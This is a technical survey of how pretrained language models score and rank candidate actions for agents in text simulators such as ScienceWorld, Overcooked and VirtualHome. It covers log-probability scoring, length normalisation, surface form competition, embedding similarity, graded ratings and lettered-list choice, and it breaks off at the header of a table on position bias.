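# Scoring an agent's actions with pretrained language models, with and without finetuning

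## Choosing the next action from a list

An action scorer is a model that gives a number to each action an agent could take next, ranking the actions from most to least promising. Researchers usually test scorers in simulators, where the agent reads a description of its surroundings, issues a command and reads what happened. One of these simulators, ScienceWorld, is a text-only model of a house and its surroundings where the agent does elementary-school science experiments.

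One ScienceWorld task is to find out whether a metal fork, located somewhere in the kitchen, conducts electricity. The agent must put the fork in a blue box if it conducts and in a green box if it doesn't. In the solution printed in *ScienceWorld* (Wang, Jansen and colleagues, 2022), the agent focuses on the fork, picks it up and carries it to a workshop, where it wires the fork into a circuit with a battery and a red light bulb. The bulb lights up, so the agent puts the fork in the blue box.

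At every step, the simulator can give the agent a list of valid actions, the commands it will accept in the current state. Golchha, Yerawar and colleagues (2024) report in *Language Guided Exploration for RL Agents in Text Environments* that this list averages around 2,000 actions. Many are irrelevant to a task about forks and circuits. Golchha et al. point out that the task description alone is enough to rule out commands involving the sink or an apple, and verbs like "eat" and "smell".

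The scorer takes a goal *g*, a history *h* of what the agent has seen and done, and a list of valid actions *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. It gives each action a score, *s*ᵢ = *f*(*g*, *h*, *a*ᵢ), and sorting the scores ranks the actions. The agent can take the top-ranked action, or the ranking can serve as a filter, as it does for Golchha and colleagues, whose second agent usually picks from the top 50. The history matters because an action's value changes during the task. For example, "pick up metal fork" is a good action in the kitchen but wastes a step once the agent is holding the fork.

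When an agent chooses from a list of valid actions, the simulator accepts every choice, but the agent still has to work out which action is useful. An agent that writes its own commands may not produce any that the simulator accepts. *Keep CALM and Explore* (Yao, Rao et al., 2020) reports that GPT-2, an early language model, failed to produce commands that text adventure games could parse when it was used without extra training. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan et al., 2020) puts the chance of producing a usable command by picking ten words or word pieces at random at about 7 in 10⁴⁴.

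### Why trial and error fails on a long list

The standard way to train an agent in a simulator is reinforcement learning. The agent acts, the environment returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure makes rewarded behaviour more likely. An agent with no prior knowledge starts by acting more or less at random, and it learns nothing until one of those actions earns a reward.

A rough calculation shows how long that can take. Suppose the list always holds 2,000 commands and the first reward requires three particular commands in the right order, with any others allowed in between. Wang and colleagues ended training episodes after 100 steps. The chance that 100 random picks contain the three commands in order is about 1 in 50,000. Their agents trained for 800,000 steps, or 8,000 full-length episodes, so an agent that kept choosing at random would most likely never get the reward.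 Real tasks are easier in some ways, because several commands may do the same job, and harder in others, because a wrong move can end the episode.

ScienceWorld reduces the problem by giving partial credit. Each task has between 2 and 15 optional subgoals, such as turning on the stove, that raise the score. Even so, Wang and colleagues found that a baseline choosing at random from the valid actions scored 0.07 or less (out of 1) on 29 of the 30 tasks. It scored 0.63 on the other task, "find a non-living thing", where nearly any object in the house is a right answer.

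*Interactive Fiction Games* (Hausknecht, Ammanabrolu and colleagues, 2019) estimates that a text adventure game with a 700-word vocabulary allows 240 billion four-word commands, of which perhaps a hundred would change anything in a given situation. An agent that chose at random from eleven stock commands, such as "north" and "take all", earned an average of 1.8% of the available points.

A shorter, more sensible list does not fix this by itself. Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 on transcripts of people playing other games and had it suggest 30 commands at each step. An agent that picked at random from the 30 also scored 1.8%, but a reinforcement learning agent that learned which suggestions to prefer scored 9.4%.

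### What a score is made of

A pretrained language model has learned a lot about forks, batteries and kitchens from ordinary text. An action's score can come from two main places inside the model.

One way to score an action is to use the language model's predictions. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a model that splits "chop" into two tokens, "ch" and "op". Given some text, the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying the probabilities of a command's tokens, each given the text before it, gives the probability of the whole command. Researchers usually work with the logarithm of this probability, the log-probability, which is negative and closer to zero for more likely text.

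A score can also come from the model's internal representation of a text. A text embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a whole text, and a good embedding model places texts with related meanings close together. A scorer can embed the task and each command separately and measure how close each command is to the task, as Golchha and colleagues do.

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed, often in the form of a probability for each action. A scorer becomes a policy when the agent acts on its scores. *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (Carta, Romac and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model this way, converting its probabilities for a few commands into a choice among them.

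There are also two ways to change the scores a model gives. Prompting changes the input text, for instance by adding an explanation of the rules, and leaves the model's weights (its learned numbers) alone. Finetuning changes the weights through further training on data from the environment. LoRA, a form of finetuning that takes less compute, freezes the original weights and trains small matrices alongside them. For the seven-billion-weight model that Tan and colleagues adapted, those matrices contained 4.2 million numbers.

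### Zero-shot, few-shot and finetuned scoring

An off-the-shelf model is a pretrained model that has not been trained on the environment. Zero-shot scoring uses such a model with no worked examples in the prompt. Few-shot scoring adds worked examples to the prompt. Finetuned scoring uses a model that has been trained further on the environment, through either demonstrations (recorded sequences of correct actions) or reward.

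Papers often call few-shot scoring "training-free" because it doesn't update the model's weights, but the examples still contain information about the simulator and were chosen by somebody who knew it. In ScienceWorld, the agent builds a circuit one terminal at a time, with commands such as "connect battery cathode to orange wire terminal 1". A prompt with one solved circuit task shows the model this wording and the order of the steps. If the model then ranks the right command first, that is partly because of the example. A fair test of general knowledge alone therefore has to be zero-shot.

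"Zero-shot" is also ambiguous, because many papers don't use it to mean "without finetuning". Wang and colleagues head their main results "zero-shot performance", but they trained every agent in that table on ScienceWorld except the random baseline. One learned from 211,092 examples taken from solved tasks. Wang and colleagues mean that the test versions of the tasks were new to the agents, with a different substance to melt or a different starting room. Golchha and colleagues use the same heading in the same sense for a system that includes a finetuned scorer. Someone skimming the two papers could easily mistake these numbers for the scores of untrained models.

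Some systems combine a frozen language model with trained parts. In *Large Language Models as Generalizable Policies for Embodied Tasks*, Szot, Schwarzer and colleagues (2023) keep a pretrained language model frozen but train new modules that feed it camera images and turn its output into actions. Because the system learned from reward in the simulator, its results belong with those of trained scorers.

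### The simulators and their lists

Seven other simulators come up repeatedly in research on action scoring. They differ a good deal in what they give a scorer to rank.

Jericho is a framework for running some thirty text adventures written by people, including *Zork*. Like ScienceWorld, it can supply the valid actions at each step. It finds them by filling command templates with the objects at hand, trying each resulting command, checking whether the game world changed, and then restoring the saved game. Hausknecht and colleagues class the use of this list as a "handicap", meaning help for the player, as in golf, and ask researchers to declare it. The search is also slow, and Yao and colleagues note that games outside Jericho may not offer a list of valid actions.

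*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) sets household chores in simulated 3D rooms, with instructions such as "Rinse off a mug and place it in the coffee maker." The agent has 13 low-level actions, most of them small movements or manipulations, and for each manipulation it must also mark the target object pixel by pixel. ALFRED has no text commands for a language model to rank, so someone must first add a layer of them.

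ALFWorld turns six types of ALFRED chore into a text game with high-level commands for going somewhere, taking an object or heating it. The game engine can list candidate commands for the text game, but the 3D version has no equivalent. Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues first trained their agents on the engine's candidates. The agents quickly overfitted and completed no tasks in the 3D rooms. Generating candidates by filling in templates instead produced thousands of commands at some steps. Recent work often gives the model only the types of command. For example, the prompt in *Test-Time Mixture of World Models for Embodied Agents in Dynamic Environments* (2026) names ten skills and leaves the model to fill in the objects.

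VirtualHome simulates furnished homes in which a character carries out short programs, such as walking to the television, switching it on and sitting on the sofa. In *VirtualHome*, Puig, Ra and colleagues (2018) animated the 12 most common actions and describe no list of valid steps. Overcooked is a cooking game in which the agent fetches, chops and serves ingredients. For both environments, Tan and colleagues made their own list of actions, worded each as a phrase such as "pick up the tomato", and had the model score the ones available at each step.

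BabyAI-Text, which Carta and colleagues adapted from an existing grid world, describes the agent's surroundings in words and offers the same six commands at every step: turn left, turn right, go forward, pick up, drop and toggle. Language Rearrangement (LangR), a household benchmark by Szot and colleagues, has 150,000 training instructions. Its simulated robot chooses at every step from 70 named skills, such as "pick(apple)" and "open(fridge)". Fixed lists like these can include actions that are impossible at the moment, so the scorer has to work out which actions are possible as well as which are useful.

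Papers still differ in which of these formats they use. The ScienceWorld prompt in *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) lists every admissible action and asks the model to choose the better of two candidates for the next step. The ScienceWorld prompt in *State2State* (2026) instead provides command templates, including both "wait" and "wait1". A language model knows what waiting is, but ordinary English doesn't explain why there are two commands for it.

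Golchha and colleagues wrote that language models can score actions without finetuning, but that "due to the idiosyncrasies" of ScienceWorld "it is beneficial to perform some finetuning." An idiosyncrasy here is a rule, command or wording that belongs to one simulator and that general knowledge would not predict. Golchha and colleagues do not say which idiosyncrasies they had in mind, and they report no ranking from the same model before finetuning. Finetuning may have helped for a different reason, since their model, BERT-base, was small even then and might have needed it in any simulator. Testing their claim would require measuring how well an off-the-shelf model ranks the same kind of list, and checking whether its mistakes cluster around the simulator's peculiarities or occur everywhere.

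## Scoring actions by the probability of their words

The most direct way to score commands with an off-the-shelf model is to rank them by their log-probability as continuations of a description of the situation. This method can score any command that someone can write down.

### The calculation, step by step

Tan and colleagues published the token probabilities behind their agent's choices in Overcooked, so readers can follow a single decision. The agent has to serve a bowl of chopped tomato. Its hands are empty, and a tomato is on a table nearby.

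The scorer first writes a prompt that describes the kitchen, the agent's empty hands and the task, and ends mid-sentence with "you should first". It then appends each of the five available commands to a separate copy of the prompt and runs the model on every copy.

The model is a version of Meta's LLaMA. The token probabilities for "pick up the tomato" are 14% for "pick", 78% for "up", 73% for "the", 29% for "tom" and 99% for "ato", which multiply to about 2.2%. The product for "take the bowl" is about 1.8%.

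For a prompt *x* and a command *a* made of the tokens *w*₁ to *w*ₘ, the score is

log P(*a* | *x*) = log P(*w*₁ | *x*) + log P(*w*₂ | *x*, *w*₁) + … + log P(*w*ₘ | *x*, *w*₁ … *w*ₘ₋₁)

Programs add logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities because a long product of small numbers soon becomes too small for a computer to store accurately.

The last step is a softmax, which turns the scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ of the *n* commands into shares that add up to 1:

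share of *a*ᵢ = exp(*s*ᵢ) / (exp(*s*₁) + … + exp(*s*ₙ))

Exponentiating a log-probability gives back the probability, so here the softmax divides each command's probability by the total for the list. "Pick up the tomato" gets 55%, "take the bowl" gets 45%, and the other three commands together get 0.1%. The agent can take the top command or draw one at random according to these probabilities. Drawing at random is useful during training because the agent sometimes tries commands that the model ranks lower.

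The five commands together received only about 4% of the model's probability, which the shares do not show. The other 96% went to continuations that the agent cannot use, including other wordings of the same commands.

Carta and colleagues considered two alternatives before choosing this method for their grid world. The first is to let the model write freely and then match its text to a command, which requires a special rule for text that matches nothing. The second is to attach a new output layer with one number per command, which needs only one run of the model per decision. But the new layer starts out untrained, while the likelihood method uses only pretrained parts of the model and works unchanged on any list of commands. Carta and colleagues credit the method to SayCan, a robot system that multiplies this score by an estimate of whether the robot can carry out the action.

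### Why longer commands score lower

Every token has a probability below 1, so each extra token pulls the product down. A long command can therefore lose to a short one even when each of its words fits the situation better. Here are two commands with invented probabilities:

| | "Serve the dish" | "Pick up the tomato" |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.2, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.9, 0.6, 0.2, 0.95 |
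| Product | 0.036 | 0.031 |
| Log-probability | −3.32 | −3.48 |
| Log-probability per token | −1.11 (3 tokens) | −0.70 (5 tokens) |
| Log-probability per word | −1.11 (3 words) | −0.87 (4 words) |

The raw score ranks "serve the dish" first. Length normalisation, which divides the log-probability by the command's length, ranks "pick up the tomato" first whether length is measured in tokens or words. Dividing by the number of tokens is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is how *LUMOS* (2026) writes the formula for scoring answers to questions. This mean is 0.33 for "serve the dish" and 0.50 for "pick up the tomato".

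The effect can be large. In a second Overcooked kitchen, the agent is holding an unchopped tomato and should put it on a cutting board. The command for this, "put the tomato on the first cutting board", is nine tokens long and has a raw share of 0.11%. "Serve the dish" gets 49%, although there is no dish to serve yet. When Tan and colleagues divide by the number of words, the cutting-board command's share rises to 20%, the highest of the eight.

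They divide by the number of words because dividing by the number of tokens overcorrects. LLaMA, for example, splits "chop" into "ch" and "op". The probability of "ch" is usually between 0 and 20%, depending on the situation, but "op" then gets 90 to 99%, since hardly anything else could follow. The second token adds almost nothing to the sum of log-probabilities but raises the divisor by one. If "ch" has a probability of 0.05 and "op" 0.99, the average log-probability is −1.50. A one-token word with a probability of 0.2 scores −1.61, so it ranks below "chop" despite being four times as likely. Counting "chop" as one word removes this advantage.

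Dividing by the number of words has the same weakness as dividing by the number of tokens, because some words are also nearly certain given the previous word. In one of Tan and colleagues' VirtualHome prompts, the agent is in a kitchen and its possible commands include "walk to the living room" and "walk to the bathroom". Both commands are five tokens long, and in both the last token, "room", is almost certain. The model gives "bath" 20% and "living" 11%, so the bathroom command has the higher raw score and the higher score per token. Per word, the living room command scores higher, 21% to 18%, only because "living room" is written as two words and "bathroom" as one.

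Other fields that score text by likelihood have had the same problem. *Beyond Metrics* (2024), an analysis of tools for testing language models, points out that two models that give every string the same probability can still get different scores per token, because they split text differently. One of the tools can also divide by the number of characters, which avoids that problem. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that length normalisation doesn't remove the bias and only makes it depend on how the model splits text. In one of its grammar tests, the correct sentence is the longer of the pair, and a model passed spuriously when scores were averaged per token.

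*LBR* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest account of why the average is biased. It ranks products for online shoppers by the likelihood of each product's title. A fixed list of titles, like a list of commands, forms a prefix tree, in which strings that start the same way share a path until they differ. Where the tree has many branches, the model has to spread its probability among them, and where it has only one or two, the next token is easy to predict. Longer titles tend to contain more of these easy tokens, which raise their average. In the paper's tests, ranking by raw scores recommended short titles too often, and ranking by length-normalised scores recommended long ones too often.

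Their remedy weights each token by the number of branches at its position. If *b*ₖ is the number of possible next tokens at position *k*, the weight is *μ*ₖ = log₂ *b*ₖ, and the score is

*s*(*a*) = (*μ*₁ log P(*w*₁) + … + *μ*ₘ log P(*w*ₘ)) / (*μ*₁ + … + *μ*ₘ)

where each probability still depends on the prompt and the earlier tokens. A token with no alternative has a weight of zero. In the kitchen, "board" would count for nothing after "cutting", because no command on the list continues in any other way. On three sets of Amazon data, this change to the scoring improved a standard measure of ranking quality by at least half. Li and colleagues had finetuned their model on shopping histories, so an off-the-shelf model ranking commands might gain less.

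*Decoding Matters* (2024), another paper on recommendation, drops length normalisation. Li and colleagues describe it as finding that titles have almost the same length once the near-certain tokens are left out, but they object that raw scores still favour short titles.

Length normalisation can also make a ranking worse. At the end of the salad task in the second kitchen, the agent is holding the finished salad and should serve it. The raw score ranks "serve the dish" second, with 28%. Dividing by the number of words cuts its share to 11% and drops it to fifth, behind moves such as putting the bowl back on a cutting board. The correct command is one of the shortest on the list, so the raw score's bias against long commands had been helping it.

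Dividing every log-probability by a word count of four or five has a less obvious side effect when an agent draws its commands at random. The division shrinks the gaps between the log-probabilities, so the commands' shares move closer together. In a VirtualHome task, the agent stands in front of a closed microwave holding a pancake. "Open the microwave" has a share of 99% before the division and 54% after. An agent that takes the top command opens the microwave either way, but after the division, one that draws at random does something else almost half the time.

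### Different words for the same act

A simulator accepts one wording for each act, but a language model spreads its probability over every plausible wording. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) named this problem after surface forms, the different strings that can express one idea. Its example is a multiple-choice question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water. The sensible option is "whirlpool bath", and another option is "puddle". A model gives much of its probability to "bathtub", a good answer that isn't on the list, and this can leave "whirlpool bath" with a lower probability than "puddle".

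The proposed correction divides an answer's probability by the probability it would have without the question:

corrected score of *a* = P(*a* | *x*) / P(*a* | *x*₀)

Here *x*₀ is a short neutral prompt from the same domain, such as "the answer is:". The ratio measures how much more likely the question makes the answer. A rare phrase has a low probability with or without the question, so its rarity largely cancels out.

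For an action scorer, the neutral prompt *x*₀ could be just "you should". Suppose the goal is to boil water and a simulator's command for turning on the stove is "activate stove", a phrase that few people use. To use invented numbers, the model might give "activate stove" a probability of 0.002 in context and "open fridge" 0.01, so "open fridge" scores higher. If their probabilities after the neutral prompt are 0.00001 and 0.001, dividing by these gives corrected scores of 200 and 10, and "activate stove" scores higher.

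Holtzman and colleagues tested the correction on 16 sets of questions with GPT-2 and GPT-3 models, without finetuning. It scored best or tied for best on 63% to 87% of the sets, depending on model size. For the largest GPT-3 model, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, was 33% with raw probability, 44% with the average per token and 58% with the corrected score.

To check that competition between wordings was the cause, they reversed one set of questions. The original questions give an event, such as a bar closing, and ask which of two causes is more plausible. In the reversed version, the model scores the same sentence about the bar after each cause, so there are no different wordings to compete for probability. All the scoring methods then gave identical results, which for most models were about as good as the corrected scores on the original questions.

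The correction also lowered scores a lot on some tasks. On HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the best continuation of a passage, the largest model scored 54% with the correction and 77% with the average per token. Many of the wrong options are odd sentences in their own right, and dividing by a sentence's general probability removes the information that it is odd.

The correction also lowers the score of any answer that suits many questions, as Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) note in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*. An agent using it could therefore undervalue commands for looking around or walking to another room, which suit many situations.

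Wiegreffe and colleagues also worked out when competition between wordings cannot change the winner. This is the case when the probability outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two candidates, because the winner would stay ahead even if all of that probability moved to the runner-up. If "whirlpool bath" has 55% and "puddle" has 35%, the remaining 10% can't close the 20-point gap. Tan and colleagues' kitchens are far from meeting this condition. When the agent is holding the unchopped tomato in the second kitchen, the eight commands on the list share only about 0.5% of the probability, so more than 99% is outside the list.

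Printing the list in the prompt can move probability onto it. Wiegreffe and colleagues tested six models on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. The models put close to 0% of their probability on the answer options when the prompt contained neither the options nor the question. Adding only the options raised this to 67% on average. But more probability on the list didn't always improve accuracy. Two models trained only to predict text did best when the prompt left the options out. The two strongest models, which had further training in following instructions, needed the options in the prompt. Dividing by general probability usually lowered their accuracy.

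Wiegreffe and colleagues therefore recommend the correction for plain text predictors, with the options left out of the prompt, and a lettered list without the correction for instruction-tuned models. Their questions had four or five options each, but an action list can be much longer. Carta and colleagues could easily list their six commands in the prompt, while listing 2,000 ScienceWorld commands of about five tokens each would add about 10,000 tokens at every step.

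### How much the phrasing matters

A likelihood score depends on the wording of both the prompt and the command. Tan and colleagues found this while building their agent, and they give four pieces of advice for writing a scorer's prompts.

The prompt should end partway through a sentence that the command completes. Their prompts end with phrases like "you should" or "your next step is to".

Commands should also include articles. "Pick up the tomato" works better than "pick up tomato", because "tomato" is extremely improbable without "the" before it. ScienceWorld's commands have no articles, as in "pick up metal fork", so scoring them as written would lower the probability of nearly every command. The usual solution is to score a natural phrase and send the simulator the matching command in its own format. In VirtualHome, for instance, the model scores "grab the pancake", and the program then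 sends a bracketed instruction with the pancake's identification number.

Mentioning a noun in the prompt makes it more likely in the command, since language models tend to give more probability to words that have already appeared. In the second kitchen, the first prompt mentions an onion that the recipe doesn't need, and the first token of "onion" gets a probability of 4.7% after "pick up the". Two steps later, the onion is out of sight, the prompt doesn't mention it, and the same token gets 0.01%.

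The last recommendation is to give the same action different names in different situations. If the agent is carrying a bowl, "put the tomato in the plate" fits the context better than "pick up the tomato", even though both phrases trigger the same action in the game.

They also tested a change in the prompt's wording while keeping the situation the same. In a VirtualHome task, the agent needs to fetch some chips, and the command is "reach for the chips". The command has a raw share of 80% when the prompt describes the chips as not "within your immediate reach", and 61% when it describes them as not "close to you". Only the first description shares the word "reach" with the command.

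A single word can affect a command's score even more. In the second kitchen, Tan and colleagues renamed "take the bowl" as "take the empty bowl" to discourage the agent from taking the bowl too early. This worked because "empty" had a probability of only 0.14% after "take the". But later in the task, when both vegetables were chopped and the agent should have taken the bowl, the command's raw share was still only 0.5% because of that word.

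This makes a zero-shot score harder to interpret. The advice about nouns is explicitly to mention the objects of the *preferred* actions, and the writers added "empty" because they knew that taking the bowl first was a mistake. The score therefore partly reflects the writers' knowledge of the task. A comparison between an off-the-shelf scorer and a finetuned one depends on how much work went into the wording for the off-the-shelf scorer, and a poor zero-shot result may only mean that nobody reworded the commands.

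### The cost of a long list

In its simplest form, the method runs the model once for every command at every step. Tan and colleagues name this as a main limitation of their system, and Carta and colleagues found it very slow even with six commands, because training takes so many steps. Carta and colleagues divided the commands among several copies of the model running in parallel, which cut the time almost in proportion to the number of copies but left the total computation the same.

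All the candidate commands follow the same prompt, so a program can process the prompt once, store the intermediate results and reuse them for every command. With a 1,000-token prompt and 2,000 commands of five tokens each, this reduces the number of tokens processed per step from about 2 million to about 11,000.

Commands that begin with the same words can also share the computation for those words. In Tan and colleagues' data, "pick up the tomato", "pick up the lettuce" and "pick up the onion" have identical probabilities for their first three tokens, because the model's input is the same up to that point. A program that follows the prefix tree computes each shared beginning once and gets the same scores as scoring each command separately.

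Constrained decoding takes even less computation because it doesn't score the whole list. The model writes a command one token at a time, and before each token the program blocks every token that couldn't lead to a valid command. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for a simulated household robot with 116 skills. The model has a vocabulary of 151,646 tokens and writes "pick red bowl" as three tokens, so there are about 3.5 quadrillion possible outputs of that length. The program blocks all but a handful of tokens at each position, so the model can only produce text that the simulator accepts.

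The simplest version is greedy: it takes the most probable allowed token at each step and never goes back, so it can miss the most probable command. Suppose the first token is "put" with probability 0.6 or "open" with probability 0.4. Three equally likely endings can follow "put", so each complete "put" command has probability 0.2. After "open", the model gives "the fridge" a probability of 0.9, so "open the fridge" has probability 0.36. Greedy decoding takes "put" and produces a command with probability 0.2, although "open the fridge" is almost twice as probable.

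Tan and colleagues' numbers include an example. At the start of the task in the second kitchen, the right move is "pick up the tomato", which has a raw share of 74%. But "take" is the most probable first token, at 15%, against 7% for "pick". A greedy decoder would choose "take", and the only command on the list that starts that way is "take the empty bowl". The decoder would then have to accept "empty" at a probability of 0.14% and finish a command whose share of the list is 0.7%. Blocking the other tokens gives the decoder no signal that it has started a command to which the model assigns a very low probability.

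Beam search reduces the risk by keeping several partial commands at each step instead of one. *Decoding Matters* cites the failures of greedy decoding as a reason recommendation systems use beam search. In the kitchen example, a beam of two would have been enough, because "pick up the" becomes more probable than "take the empty" at the third token. Beam search can still drop a good command that starts with an improbable word, and it produces only as many commands as the beam is wide. A decoder would need a beam of at least 50 to produce the shortlist that Golchha and colleagues use, while scoring the whole tree ranks every command.

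## Scoring actions by similarity, rating or verdict

A likelihood score changes with the wording of a command. An off-the-shelf model can also score a command by comparing its meaning with that of another text, by grading it, by picking it from a list, or by judging whether it is correct.

### Similarity to another text

A similarity scorer takes a reference text and a list of commands. An embedding model turns each of them into a vector, and each command's score is the cosine of the angle between its vector *v* and the reference vector *u*:

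cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

The score is 1 when the vectors point the same way and lower when the texts have less in common. The reference text can be the goal or a free-form step that a language model has written.

*Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) tested GPT-3 on household chores in the VirtualHome simulator. GPT-3 was shown one chore with its steps, then asked for the steps of a new chore, which this report counts as few-shot despite the title. Ten annotators judged GPT-3's plans correct 78% of the time, compared with 70% for plans written by people, who had to use an interface that allowed only the simulator's own actions. But VirtualHome could carry out only 8% of GPT-3's plans. The model wrote steps like "microwave the chocolate milk", which matches no command, or "open TV" where the simulator expects "switch on TV".

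To repair this, Huang and colleagues listed all 47,522 steps that VirtualHome allows and embedded them once, in advance, with an off-the-shelf model called Sentence-RoBERTa. GPT-3 then wrote several versions of the next step. The program compared each written version *â* with each allowed step *a* and computed

*s*(*â*, *a*) = cos(*f*(*â*), *f*(*a*)) + *β* × (mean log-probability of *â* per token)

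where *f* is the embedding model and *β* sets how much GPT-3's own preference counts. Suppose *β* is 0.3 and GPT-3 writes "open the TV", with a mean log-probability of −0.4, and "sit on sofa", with −1.2. These numbers are invented. If the closest allowed step to the first is "switch on television", with a cosine of 0.80, it scores 0.68. The second matches an allowed step exactly, so its cosine is 1, but it scores only 0.64. The agent switches on the television. The program adds the winning step to the prompt, so GPT-3 writes the next step after reading one that the simulator accepts.

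With the full method, VirtualHome could carry out 73% of GPT-3's plans, but the annotators judged only 66% correct. For Codex, a model trained on code, the method also raised the share of plans that ran, from 18% to 79%, and lowered the share judged correct, from 65% to 55%. The standard errors on the correctness figures are between 5 and 8 points, so either drop alone could be chance, though correctness fell for both models.

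The method also chose a worked example similar to each new chore and corrected the plan as it went along, so the mapping accounts for only part of its performance. When Huang and colleagues removed only the mapping, GPT-3 fell from 73% to 36%, a bigger drop than from removing either of the other parts. The size of the embedding model mattered little. Four BERT and RoBERTa models gave between 68% and 78%, while averaging older word vectors gave 47%.

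They traced the loss of correctness to two problems. The mapping did badly on compound instructions such as "brush teeth with toothbrush and toothpaste", which no single allowed step covers. Some plans also stopped too early, partly because VirtualHome lacks actions that some chores need, and the program ends a plan when no allowed step is close enough.

In this system GPT-3 decides what to do and the embedding model only finds the nearest wording. If the reference text is the goal itself, no part of the system decides what to do next. In ScienceWorld, for example, "pick up metal fork" is close to a goal about a metal fork, and it stays just as close once the agent is holding the fork. At the end of the task, the agent has to choose between a blue box and a green box. The goal mentions both, so the two commands should score almost the same, even though the light bulb has already shown which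 box is right. Adding the history to the reference text lets the scores change from step to step, but an embedding still mostly measures shared topic. Golchha and colleagues address this by training their embedding model on pairs of tasks and correct actions.

*Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared similarity with usefulness by taking descriptions of an environment and deleting either irrelevant content or the object that the agent needed for its next action. BERTScore, a similarity measure built on embeddings, gave a higher score to the descriptions without the needed object (0.974) than to those without the irrelevant content (0.859), because deleting one object leaves most of the words in place. A measure based on the probability that a frozen language model assigned to the recorded next action ranked them correctly, with scores of 0.100 and 0.763. These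 texts were descriptions, which are longer than commands, and in a command the one word that matters can be a color such as "blue" or "green".

### Asking for a rating

The scorer can also describe the situation to the model, ask for a numerical grade for each command, and rank the commands by grade.

*From Assumptions to Actions* (Seo, Lim and colleagues, 2026) uses ratings to choose actions for household agents that work in pairs. The language model first lists assumptions, such as that the bathroom cabinet contains a fork, and an action to suit each case. It then grades each case from 1 to 5 on the likelihood of the assumptions, the action's gain towards the goal, and the action's cost. The prompt explains the grades. For example, a gain of 5 means that the action directly satisfies the goal or is the most useful next step, and a cost of 5 covers walks of more than 15 metres. The final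 score is likelihood times gain, minus cost.

To check the grades, four experts rated the same cases from ten tasks. The model's grades were off by an average of 0.91 points for likelihood, 1.10 for gain and 0.88 for cost. Seo and colleagues call this strong alignment, but the scale has only five points. If the experts had used all five grades equally often, a model that always answered 3 would have been off by 1.2 points on average. Gain is the criterion closest to what an action scorer needs, and it had the largest error. However, average error doesn't show whether the ranking is right, because a model that graded everything exactly one point too high would have an error of 1 and a perfect ranking.

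Other results from the study suggest that the ratings are somewhat informative. Cases whose assumptions the experts judged valid got an average final score of 3.63, and cases with at least one invalid assumption got 2.51. With GPT-4o mini, the agents needed 42.8 steps per task with the ratings and 47.3 without them. Asking the model to pick an action from the list took 46.7 steps, so the assumptions reduced the number of steps only when the model also rated them. Picking from the list used about 27,000 tokens, against 44,000 for the full system.

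Whole-number grades produce many ties. If a scorer grades 2,000 ScienceWorld commands from 1 to 5, at least 400 must share a grade. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) had models grade pairs of chatbot answers from 1 to 9 and compared the grades with people's preferences. The most likely grade was the same for both answers in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o and 35% with Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. On a scale from 1 to 99, 20% of pairs were still tied with GPT-4o and 24% with Llama-3.1-8B.

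The usual remedy is to read the probabilities of all the grades and take their average:

expected rating = 1 × *p*₁ + 2 × *p*₂ + … + *K* × *p*ₖ

Here *K* is the highest grade and each *p* is the probability of one grade's token, divided by the total probability of all the grade tokens. Suppose a model gives one command a 10% chance of a 3, 60% of a 4 and 30% of a 5. It gives another command a 10% chance of a 2, 30% of a 3 and 60% of a 4. The most likely grade is 4 for both, but the expected ratings are 4.2 and 3.5.

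In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests, the expected rating was more accurate than the most likely answer in 92 of 120 comparisons. On the pairs where GPT-4o had given a tie, the expected rating was 72% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

Asking the model to reason first can undo some of this gain, because the reasoning commits the model to one line of thought before it gives a grade. When GPT-4o reasoned first, the spread of its grades fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on a 0-to-1 scale. Llama-3.1-8B's expected ratings were right 79% of the time without reasoning and 73% with it.

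This works well only if each grade is a single token. As *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) explains, a model writes 3.8 as "3", "." and "8", so the probability of "3" at the first position covers every rating from 3.0 to 3.9. A scale of single digits avoids this problem, and the expected rating can still be a decimal.

A simpler alternative is to rank by the probability of the top grade alone. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking*, compared the two methods on job candidates, using a model they had finetuned. The expected rating put 73.5% of pairs in the right order, and the top-grade probability 73.1%. The expected rating gained most among the weak candidates, while the top-grade probability was slightly better at separating 5s and 4s from 3s. An agent that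 only takes the best command might therefore lose nothing by using the top-grade probability, but a filter that keeps 50 commands depends more on the middle of the scale.

### Choosing from a lettered list

The scorer can also show the model all the commands at once, each labeled with a letter, and ask for the best one. Each letter's probability is then that command's score. Because every letter is a single token, long commands are not penalized for their length, and different wordings of the same command do not split its probability. If the scorer reads only the model's answer and not the probabilities, it gets the top choice but no ranking of the rest.

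Long lists of commands lengthen the prompt at every step, and single letters can label only 26 commands. Numbers can label more, but many models split a number like 1,374 into several tokens, as they do with a rating such as 3.8.

Models also favour certain positions in a list, whatever option appears there. *SCOPE* (2025) reports that ChatGPT, LLaMA models and Gemini 1.5 Flash tended to pick the first option most often.

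Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, measured how much position bias affects accuracy. They ran MMLU's four-option exam questions four times, with the right answer always at A, then always at B, and so on. A model without position bias would score the same each time. The table gives the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst positions, in percentage points.

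| Model | Answers at once, no examples | Answers at once, five examples | Reasons first, no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
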